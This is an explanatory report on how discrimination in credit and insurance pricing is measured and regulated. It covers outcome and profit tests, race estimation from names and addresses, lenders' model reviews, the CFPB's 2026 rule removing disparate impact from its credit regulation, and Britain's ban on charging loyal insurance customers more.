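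The choice of controls can substantially change the size of a measured disparity. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. The premiums were quotes for a standard driver with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. After controls for age and sex, Black voters faced premiums $2.55 a month higher than White voters. Adding controls for the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment cut the gap to $1.74. The smaller figure is the relevant one only if an insurer may charge a careful driver more because her neighbors are poor, and the regression can't determine whether that is allowed.

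### The outcome test

Another approach is to compare repayment rates among only the borrowers a lender approved. The economist Gary Becker proposed this outcome test in the 1950s. If approved borrowers from one group repay more often than those from another, the lender may have been accepting only exceptionally safe applicants from the first group. An auditor can run the test without knowing which variables the lender used.

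The outcome test has a serious flaw. Suppose a lender judges everyone's risk correctly and accepts anyone whose chance of default is at most 10 percent. From group A it accepts 300 people with a 2 percent risk and 100 with a 10 percent risk, and 16 of the 400 default, or 4 percent. From group B it accepts 100 people with a 2 percent risk and 300 with a 10 percent risk, and 32 of the 400 default, or 8 percent. The lender applied the same cut-off to both groups, but an auditor using the outcome test would conclude that it had favored group B.

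The same auditor could also miss real discrimination. Suppose the lender sets a stricter cut-off of 6 percent for group B, and accepts 100 people with a 2 percent risk and 300 with a 6 percent risk. Group B's default rate is now 5 percent, which is above group A's 4 percent, so the lender still appears to favor group B even though it is treating that group more harshly.

A lender's standard shows in the riskiest people it will accept, its marginal borrowers, but the test averages over everyone it accepted, including people who were never in doubt. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example in which a single cut-off of 50 percent produces repayment rates of 71 percent in one group and 64 percent in the other. Among real borrowers, Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimate in *How Costly is Noise?*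 that those who only just qualified defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in the same group. Becker's theory predicts that an unbiased lender's marginal borrowers will be equally risky in every group, and Blattner and Nelson could not reject that hypothesis.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, tried to fix the outcome test by estimating each group's cut-off and its spread of risks together. Using 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that inframarginality can make the ordinary test misleading in practice. But their estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, which can't be confirmed from the data.

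Gaebler and Goel infer discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. In their example with the 50 percent cut-off, the group that repaid more often was also more likely to get loans, so this combined test would not indicate discrimination. The test needs a weaker assumption. They prove that it is right whenever a given group's share of the people at each level of estimated risk either only rises or only falls as risk increases. This assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches. It can fail if risks are much more spread out in one group than in the other. In their counterexample, a lender applies the same cut-off to both groups. One group has a 50 percent approval rate and a 62 percent repayment rate, and the other has a 38 percent approval rate and a 67 percent repayment rate, so the test wrongly indicates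 discrimination.

Coots and colleagues compare profits instead of defaults. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to a riskier group should default more often but earn about the same return. The study covered 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. This suggests that the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much.

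The study checks two other possible explanations. A cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them. Some groups might shop around more, but the pattern persisted in a simulation where everybody took the first offer. The most likely cause is that the platform's model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The researchers never saw that model, but one they trained on the same variables made both errors. Their test covers only the pricing of loans that the platform made, so a lender that refused a random half of its minority applicants and charged the rest fairly would pass.

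### Why one score can't satisfy every standard

A score is calibrated if people with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to. The online platform's model apparently failed this standard. Even when a lender meets it, the lender's mistakes generally can't fall equally on both groups.

A hypothetical lender scores applicants as either low-risk or high-risk. Of the low-risk applicants, 10 percent would default, and of the high-risk applicants, 60 percent would. Both rates hold in each group, so the score is calibrated. The lender refuses all high-risk applicants.

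| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk score | 80, of whom 8 would default | 40, of whom 4 would default |
| High-risk score | 20, of whom 12 would default | 60, of whom 36 would default |
| Base rate of default | 20% | 40% |
| Good borrowers refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

A person in group B who would have repaid is four times as likely to be turned away as a similar person in group A, even though the score is not wrong about anybody in particular. More people in group B have high-risk scores, and 40 percent of the people with such scores would have repaid, so a larger share of group B's good borrowers are turned away because the score is uncertain.

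A finer score doesn't remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, and suppose that the average score is x among defaulters and y among repayers, the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. For the two groups in the table, this gives 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the score predicts every default perfectly. Short of that, or of equal base rates, one of the standards has to give way. (With a finer score, the error rates at one particular cut-off may happen to match, but the average scores cannot.)

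The lender could try to equalize the errors by hand. To refuse only 10 percent of group B's good borrowers, it would have to approve 45 of the 60 people with high-risk scores, and 27 of those would default. It would then approve 31 of group B's 40 defaulters, or 78 percent, compared with 40 percent of group A's. It would also treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

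Another standard is equal approval rates, but when base rates differ between groups, a lender can usually meet it only by failing a different standard. A regulator who demands "fairness" without naming a measure therefore lets each firm report whichever measure it passes. Error rates are also hard to measure in practice, because a lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

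### Guessing race from a name and an address

The examples so far assume that the auditor knows everyone's group. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, so the auditor has to estimate it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency applied it.

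The analyst first looks up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names. According to that list, 73 percent of people named Smith are non-Hispanic White, so any Smith starts with a 73 percent probability. The analyst then locates the applicant's address in a census block group, a small area for which the census publishes racial composition, and updates the probability with Bayes' theorem:

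P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′

Here r is the racial group, s the surname and g the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in the area. Suppose for simplicity that the 27 percent of Smiths who aren't White are all Black, and that the block group is home to 5 in every million White adults and 50 in every million Black adults. The products are 0.73 × 5 = 3.65 for White and 0.27 × 50 = 13.5 for Black, so the probability that a Smith living there is Black is 13.5 ÷ (3.65 + 13.5), or 79 percent. The surname list covers about 90 percent of the population, and the CFPB dropped applicants whose surnames weren't on it.

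The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. For example, relatives often live near each other. The census also puts Indian and Chinese Americans in one category, although they have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

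Even a modest error rate in assigning people to groups can distort a disparity considerably. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15 percent when the method is used on Florida voters. The lender in the earlier example approves 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, with 1,000 applicants from each. If the analyst puts a random 20 percent of each group in the wrong one, the people she labels A have an approval rate of 57 percent and the people she labels B have a rate of 48 percent. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

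Analysts often count applicants fractionally instead of assigning each one a single race, so a person with a 79 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.79 of a Black applicant. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard estimates are still biased unless the decision is unrelated to race among applicants with the same surname, address and other recorded facts. This is close to assuming that the lender doesn't discriminate.

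Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, measured the error on 54,248 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, where applicants had reported their race. The true ratio of Black to White approval rates was 86.9 percent. The usual estimators all put it closer to equality, and fractional counting typically missed by 10.6 percentage points. A regression on the probabilities, with census figures adjusted to applicants' incomes, missed by 2.2 points. The test favored that method, though, because public mortgage data contain no names and the researchers invented surnames that were related to approval only through race, as the method requires.

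Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found a similar bias among small businesses seeking loans through an online marketplace. They classified owners' race from LinkedIn photographs, and for borrowers who had stated their race, these classifications were far more accurate than BISG's. The approval rate for Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points lower when race was classified from photographs, but only 1.3 points lower when BISG was used. They also warn that a lender whose regulator relies on BISG can shrink the measured gap by approving more people whom BISG classifies as Black, whether or not they are.

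In other data, BISG overstates disparities. According to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, an industry study found that BISG inflated interest-rate disparities for African Americans by 87 percent. In the North Carolina insurance data, the gap between Black and White voters was $2.66 a month by self-reported race and $3.42 by a version of BISG that also uses first names. Xin and colleagues calculate that mislabeling by itself would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. The gap grew instead because the formula tends to assign people to the racial group that dominates their neighborhood, and premiums in this dataset also vary by neighborhood. The effect may be unusually strong in this study because, by design, every driver of the same age and sex in a zip code has the same premium.

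An auditor therefore can't correct a BISG estimate by adding a standard percentage, and often won't know whether it is too high or too low. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such results as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's actual race and run the tests without sharing the data with insurers. Insurance regulators may need to decide on these proposals soon, because Colorado's draft test relies on race estimated with BISG.

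### Cause, justification and legality

An adverse impact ratio with a large z-score shows that a gap is too big to attribute to chance, but not why the gap exists. A regression gap comes closer to identifying a cause, but unless the auditor controlled for everything else a loan officer considered, it isn't good evidence that the officer used race. If a model uses race as an input, rerunning a file with only the race changed shows whether race affected the score. If race isn't an input, the score can't change, and the auditor has to find out which variables are acting as proxies. Coots and colleagues had every variable the online platform used and still couldn't determine why its risk estimates were inaccurate for some groups. A gap between groups also can't explain why any one person was refused.

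The outcome and profit tests are better evidence about justification because they compare a lender's decisions with what borrowers later did. This matters in credit, where Coots and colleagues report that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for a disparity. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" justified charging African American borrowers more. So a lender that earned extra profit from one group because its members rarely shop around would have explained its profit gap without justifying it. Calibration is also relevant to justification, since it shows whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Unequal error rates are weaker evidence, because a calibrated score will usually produce them when base rates differ.

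None of these tests establishes a violation of the law by itself. In a disparate-impact case, a ratio and a z-score help only with the plaintiff's first step, showing that a specific policy produces a statistically significant disparity. Even when a test correctly identifies a problem, the fix may be unlawful. Coots and colleagues made their own model's risk estimates accurate for every group by adding race and sex, but a lender's use of such a model would be disparate treatment. They estimate that using it would raise the approval rate by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower it by 3 points for Black applicants.

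The legal weight of a disparity also depends on who brings the case. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from its credit regulation, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have consistently found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits disparate impact. A ratio of 0.75 could therefore still help start a private lawsuit over a credit model.

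## Did fair-lending examinations change credit models?

A lawsuit over a credit model can't begin until someone notices a disparity, and a rejected applicant sees only her own file. US employment law has a similar problem because it relies mostly on workers to complain to the EEOC, which investigates and then sues the employer or lets the worker sue. Loan applicants can complain and sue too, but the CFPB and other financial regulators also supervise lenders. Examiners can direct a lender to correct weaknesses in how it tests its models, and can take formal enforcement action if it doesn't.

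Supervision is confidential, so outsiders knew little about how lenders responded to it until Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. The interviewees came from dozens of organizations, but none worked for a smaller lender or a state regulator. They described the system as it stood before the CFPB's 2026 rule. They also had reasons to be discreet, and the researchers did not test any models.

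### How a lender checks a model

Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. The team usually starts by sorting models by risk. It looks most closely at models that approve loans or set interest rates because they affect customers most directly.

The team then checks the model's variables for protected characteristics and obvious proxies. It asks whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and may calculate how strongly each one correlates with a protected characteristic. Lenders often keep color-coded lists in which red variables are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear relationship to credit.

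This review is meant to prevent disparate treatment. Lenders also test high-risk models for disparate impact, typically with adverse impact ratios, standardized mean differences or marginal effects, using BISG to estimate race. One lender instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considered the risk low if the model didn't widen the historical gap. This check is weak because a model can predict a group's average correctly and still be wrong about many of its members.

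If the team finds a disparity that it considers significant, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative. In the usual method, called drop-one, staff remove one variable, retrain the model and measure how its accuracy and the disparity change, then put the variable back and remove the next. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1 to 2 percent of the original.

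A lender that wants to launch a model despite a disparity often writes a justification memo for its regulator. The memo describes the model, its variables and the test results. It also lists any viable alternatives and explains why the lender adopted or rejected them.

At many lenders, the people who build the models can't see data on race, and at some they can't see the test results either. One engineer described modelers being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modelers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but capped the number of runs because a modeler who tried 150 versions could indirectly tune the model to race.

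Lenders take these precautions because they fear that using race while developing a model, even to shrink a racial gap, would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law, but it has kept many lenders from using methods that correct a model with group data during training. Researchers generally consider those methods more effective than leaving race out. An engineer whose firm adopted a newer method called it "way more impactful" than drop-one.

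### What the examiners changed

Interviewees said examinations, rather than lawsuits, were the main reason for specific fair-lending work. One lawyer's firm searched for alternatives and documented the search mostly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Enforcement against other firms also helped, because a fair-lending team could point to a new settlement when it asked management to do more.

Lenders' testing closely followed what regulators asked for, which is better evidence than praise from compliance staff, who might be expected to favor the system that employs them. Many lenders took the CFPB's paper on BISG as tacit permission to estimate race, and the method spread. One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex and had little interest in the other characteristics the law covers, such as religion and national origin, because regulators were satisfied. An interviewee who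 knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there, and expected none unless someone required it.

Examinations therefore changed what lenders did before launching a model, but it is much less clear how often they changed the models themselves. A former regulator said companies generally did no more than drop or alter variables, and several engineers thought drop-one no longer worked on complex models, where other variables can stand in for the missing one. One bank often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them and unsure what it would change. The study does not report how many applicants got a loan or a lower rate because of this work.

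### A small search for an alternative

A lender can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing money, but only through certain changes. Suppose a lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $1,800 on each default, so it breaks even on borrowers with a 10 percent chance of default. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
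| No missed payments, long credit history | 600 | 450 | 4% |
| No missed payments, short history, steady rent payments | 50 | 150 | 6% |
| No missed payments, short history, irregular rent payments | 100 | 150 | 20% |
| Missed payments, long history | 200 | 100 | 30% |
| Missed payments, short history | 50 | 150 | 30% |

The lender has no data on rent. Applicants with clean but short histories have a 14 percent chance of default on average, so its model rejects them all and approves only the applicants in the first row. The next table compares that model with four alternatives.

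| Who gets a loan | Group A | Group B | Approval ratio | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no missed payments and a long history | 600 | 450 | 0.75 | $126,000 |
| Drop missed payments: anyone with a long history | 800 | 550 | 0.69 | $6,000 |
| Drop history: anyone with no missed payments | 750 | 750 | 1.00 | $92,000 |
| No missed payments, and a long history or steady rent; rent records bought for everyone | 650 | 600 | 0.92 | $124,000 |
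| The same, with rent records bought only where they matter | 650 | 600 | 0.92 | $137,950 |

A drop-one search tries only the second and third models. Dropping missed payments increases the disparity and lowers profit. Dropping credit history eliminates the disparity but reduces profit by 27 percent, so a firm that stopped there could write in its memo that it had found no viable alternative.

Buying rent records for every applicant, at $9 each, would let the lender approve the people in the second row of the first table, but profit would fall by 1.6 percent. A lender that tolerates a 2 percent loss would accept that, but one that tolerates only 1 percent would not. However, the lender needs the records only for the 450 applicants with clean, short histories. If it buys only those, the alternative is more profitable than the original, so even a lender that tolerates no loss could adopt it.

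A real lender has to estimate the chances of default, which makes less discriminatory alternatives harder to identify. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) examines this problem. With perfect hindsight, a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists. Approving one more person from group B who would have repaid, and refusing one from group A who defaulted, would reduce both the disparity and the number of errors. But nobody could have picked those two people in advance, so an alternative has to work on applicants whose data weren't used to find it. The paper concludes that the definition of a less discriminatory alternative can't be purely numerical and must include a judgment about what was reasonable.

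Chance also makes models harder to compare. Suppose a lender tests two equally accurate models on the same 2,000 past borrowers, and the models disagree about 200 of them. Luck alone would typically make one look better by about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point loss of accuracy may not be real. In a large search, chance can also make a model look better than it is, because the best of a thousand candidates on one sample probably owes part of its score to luck. The lender should test that model on a new sample before relying on it.

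Differences in default rates also limit how accurate a lender can be while reducing a disparity in approvals. If 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would default, a perfect model approves 80 of every 100 applicants from A and 60 of every 100 from B, a ratio of 0.75. To raise the ratio to 0.8, the lender has to get at least 4 of those 200 decisions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 98 percent. With equal approval rates, it can't exceed 90 percent. Real credit models make many mistakes, which usually leaves some room to reduce a disparity without adding errors.

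Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice, they find that simple searches that take little compute often succeed. More troubling, they point out that a lender can narrow a gap without helping borrowers, either by refusing more people in group A, which helps nobody in group B, or by approving people in group B who will default and be worse off for having borrowed. A test that considers only the gap and the lender's profit could count either change as an improvement.

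Plaintiffs have a harder time than examiners finding less discriminatory models. In an employment case, once the employer has justified a disparity, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, point out that most plaintiffs lack the computing power and data to train a competing model, while firms resist sharing theirs as trade secrets. They propose that a plaintiff train as few as seven small models and extrapolate how little disparity a larger model could have at each level of performance. So far they have tested this only on synthetic data, and the firm would still have to share a sample of its training data and disclose roughly how large its model is. An examiner can ask the lender to search for less discriminatory models and then inspect its records.

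### Who decides how much accuracy to give up?

At the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, business executives made the final choice. The fair-lending team could recommend an alternative model, but an executive could decide that it wasn't worth the loss in performance and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Lenders nearly always decided case by case how much loss was acceptable, in arguments between the staff responsible for accuracy and those responsible for fairness. Some lenders measured performance with statistical scores, while others forecast the dollars they would lose.

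Some firms would not accept any loss of predictive performance. A vendor described modelers whose original model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separated defaulters from repayers, and who would not consider alternatives that scored 0.49 or 0.48. The same vendor noted that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 to 5 percent before they retrain it, and asked why a similar decline was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. The comparison isn't exact, because lenders tolerate gradual decline partly to save the cost of retraining. Still, a firm that accepts such losses for convenience will find it hard to argue that a smaller one would seriously harm its business.

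Regulators never specified an acceptable loss, and several interviewees wished they would. A number would have made it harder for executives to dismiss every alternative. But the vagueness left some firms free to try better methods. If regulators had written detailed instructions around drop-one, lenders might have had even less reason to abandon it.

A disagreement over how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce racial disparities became public at Upstart, an online lending platform that uses information about education and employment as well as credit records. In 2020, after the Student Borrower Protection Center criticized its use of data on applicants' colleges, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. The monitor found substantially lower approval rates for Black applicants and searched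 for alternative models with smaller disparities. According to its final report, published in 2024, the monitor wanted to treat an alternative as comparable if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the original's. Upstart did not accept that approach, and the monitorship ended with the question unresolved.

The monitor could reasonably argue that a difference that could easily be due to chance was a poor reason to reject a fairer model. Upstart could reasonably reply that a real difference can be too small to detect in a test sample and may still cost a good deal of money over many loans. The monitor could only make recommendations, so the final decision was Upstart's.

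State enforcers have more power. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that it had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest also had to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Earnest was justified in using the college default rate, and the settlement alone doesn't show whether Earnest then approved different people.

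### The federal government abandons disparate impact

Federal supervision changed before the rules did. In 2025 the CFPB said in a memo that it would no longer conduct bias assessments or bring enforcement cases based solely on statistical evidence. According to Black and colleagues, this essentially ended its reviews of potential disparate impact. The executive order against disparate impact followed that April. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took similar steps, removing disparate impact from its guidance and deferring fair-lending examinations. Because examiners could expect more of lenders than the written rules spelled out, new leadership could lower those expectations without changing the rules.

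In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule unchanged on April 22, 2026. Under the rule, a lender may not use a neutral variable as a proxy to intentionally favor or disadvantage a protected group, but an unintended effect no longer violates the regulation. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programs that expand access to credit.

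Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) praises the rule as a disciplined return to the statute's text. In American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, the president of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition called the rule "a major step back."

### Should an unintended effect be illegal?

The old rule already let lenders justify a disparity by showing a business need. The dispute is over whether a disparity that a lender can't justify is illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate.

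The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the quoted phrase describes a result. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids a creditor to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, and the CFPB finds no reference to results in that wording.

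It also compares the exemptions in the two laws. The Fair Housing Act lets appraisers consider factors other than race, and this permission would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. The credit law's exemptions, such as the one for using age in a statistically sound credit score, cover only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment.

Opponents answer that *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case, itself used the phrase "on the basis of," and that Congress wrote the credit law three years later. A 1976 Senate report endorsed *Griggs* as a guide and said that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices." Under the Act, courts setting punitive damages must also consider how far a violation was intentional, which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive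 Relief* (2026) adds that bills to require proof of intent failed in Congress in 1995 and 1997.

The CFPB replies that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and that intent ranges from recklessness to deliberate purpose. It gives the Senate report little weight because Congress does not enact committee reports.

The opponents' best precedent may be another part of the 2015 decision. The Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on real-estate transactions, including home loans, even though that section has no language about effects and closely resembles the credit law. The CFPB answers that the section contains the appraisers' exemption and the credit law has no similar exemption. The Court explained so little that it is hard to know whether this difference matters. Commenters on the rule reported that the Ninth Circuit had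 held that the credit law covers disparate impact, while the Sixth and D.C. Circuits had only assumed so.

The CFPB worries that lenders will consider race to avoid liability, or reject new methods because they can't predict the effects. An industry group told the agency that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers and to drop policies that keep them from doing so. Opponents respond that intent is hard to prove, especially in automated lending, and that a model trained on past decisions can reproduce old discrimination without anyone intending it.

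The interviews by Black and colleagues offer some evidence on these claims. Many lenders worked hard to keep information about race from their modelers, which suggests that the law against disparate treatment was already limiting what the CFPB feared. But a few firms used group data to choose among finished models, which a critic could call taking race into account. The interviews gave little support to the industry group's view of incentives, since several interviewees said their firms would not have done the work without legal pressure. In the worked example above, the lender could have raised its profit by looking for a fairer model, but it could not have seen this from its existing data.

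Nobody has shown that this testing increased lending to the groups it was meant to help. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that there was no clear evidence of such a benefit and submitted data suggesting the opposite. The CFPB expects the rule to save lenders money on testing models, documenting business needs, evaluating alternatives and going through examinations, but it had no data to estimate how much. It put the one-time cost of adjusting to the rule at no more than $5,600 to $9,600 per lender. It also acknowledged that the rule could reduce legal protections for consumers and affect some people's access to credit.

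### What lenders must still do

Disparate treatment remains illegal, and lenders must still keep records and send adverse action notices. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal wouldn't undo the Supreme Court's decision.

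State law now matters more for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reports that every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, although not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the federal credit law, but she would have to persuade the court that the CFPB has misread it. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges do not have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

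Large lenders therefore have reasons to keep testing. Several industry groups that supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. One commenter predicted little change in banks' compliance programs because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. But the interviewees said examinations had motivated lenders more than lawsuits had, so lenders may feel less pressure under the remaining laws.

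The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first challenge to the rule on May 27, 2026, in federal court in Washington. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB failed to analyze the rule's costs properly, and that Russell Vought, the agency's acting director, lacked the authority to issue it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that they did not ask the judge to block the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. Rouzer reports that the second suit, filed in Massachusetts in October, challenges the same three sets of changes.

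Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination. They allege that they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on these services or dropping them. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, and no court has tested their claim yet, but it is what one would expect from the interviews.

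## Which outcome rules worked in insurance?

Insurers have faced less pressure than lenders to test their models for disparities, but US regulators have judged their prices for much longer. State laws generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it brings in much more than the insurer needs for claims, expenses and a reasonable profit. It is inadequate if it brings in so little that the insurer might not be able to pay claims.

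"Unfairly discriminatory" traditionally means unrelated to expected cost. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $500 a year in claims for one driver and $700 for another. Under this standard, charging them $600 and $800 is fair. Charging both $700 is unfair to the first driver, who would be paying for part of the second driver's risk. Charging different premiums to two drivers with the same expected claims is also unfair.

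The standard therefore allows a group to pay more on average than another if its members cost more to insure. Legislatures can still ban insurers from using particular facts, but they have left many unbanned. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), car insurers in most of the United States could use a driver's age, sex and marital status directly. The standard is also hard to enforce, because a regulator has to compare each price with an expected cost, and the insurer usually supplies the estimate of that cost.

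### Britain's ban on charging loyal customers more

A British rule avoids this difficulty by comparing one price with another. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, reported that most home and motor insurers were using complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch. Those customers paid more each year they stayed, a practice called price walking. Since January 1, 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one.

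Suppose a woman has insured her car with the same company for five years, and the company offers to renew her policy for £540. The company must be able to show what it would quote her today if she were a new customer with the same details, buying through the same channel. If that quote is £480, the renewal offer breaks the rule. An examiner can check this by rerunning her file with only her status as an existing customer changed, without knowing how the company's model works.

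Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined what happened after the ban in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own rule, though an outside academic reviewed the study. They obtained records on about 10 percent of customers at 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, from the start of 2019 to March 2024.

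| Average price | New customers | Existing customers | Who paid more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, before the ban | £176.64 | £272.02 | Existing, by £95.38 |
| Home, after the ban | £222.36 | £271.53 | Existing, by £49.17 |
| Motor, before the ban | £458.24 | £437.48 | New, by £20.76 |
| Motor, after the ban | £569.38 | £460.19 | New, by £109.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers almost halved. New customers paid more than before, while existing customers paid about the same despite high inflation. In motor insurance the gap grew, which the FCA also counts as a success. Drivers who renew tend to be safer than new customers, so when both groups paid similar prices, insurers made more money from those who renewed.

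The raw price gap can therefore mislead. Chan and colleagues also compared profit margins, meaning the share of the price left after expected claims. Before the ban, margins rose the longer a customer had stayed. After the ban, they rose much less with the length of a customer's stay, although insurers still earned somewhat more from long-standing customers. This comparison is less reliable than the price comparison because several firms changed how they calculated expected claims during the period.

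Finding out whether the ban lowered prices overall was harder, because inflation was pushing premiums up and the ban covered every insurer, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues compared policies that the ban affected to different degrees. They grouped policies by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, and estimated how steeply margins in each group had risen with each extra year of loyalty before 2022. If the ban lowered prices, groups with a lot of price walking should have become cheaper relative to groups with little.

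The ban on price walking saved motor insurance customers an estimated £6.63 per policy, about 1.3 percent of the average premium, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save drivers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. The study found no statistically significant effect in home insurance. Its method assumes that without the ban, prices in the different groups would have continued to move in parallel. It would also miss any effect that spread through competition to insurers that had never practiced price walking.

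The FCA enforces the rule by requiring a senior manager at each firm to confirm compliance every year and by collecting data on prices by how long customers have been with the firm. It investigates when the data or complaints look suspicious. Most of the breaches it has found were technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed, and firms have corrected these for the customers affected. Some groups of policies still show margins rising with loyalty, but firms could usually explain why. People who choose a policy for reasons other than price are more likely to stay, so a policy with a high margin gradually builds up loyal customers without the insurer raising anyone's price.

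A rule that compares two prices also gives insurers a reason to manipulate the comparison. Chan and colleagues describe a strategy called brand cycling. Suppose an insurer launches a brand at £400 and, once it has enough customers, raises the price to £520 for new and existing customers. Few new customers buy at £520, but existing ones who don't shop around will pay it. The insurer then launches a second brand at £400. Each brand charges new and renewing customers the same, yet the first brand's loyal customers pay £120 more than they need to. The FCA judges such cases one at a time.

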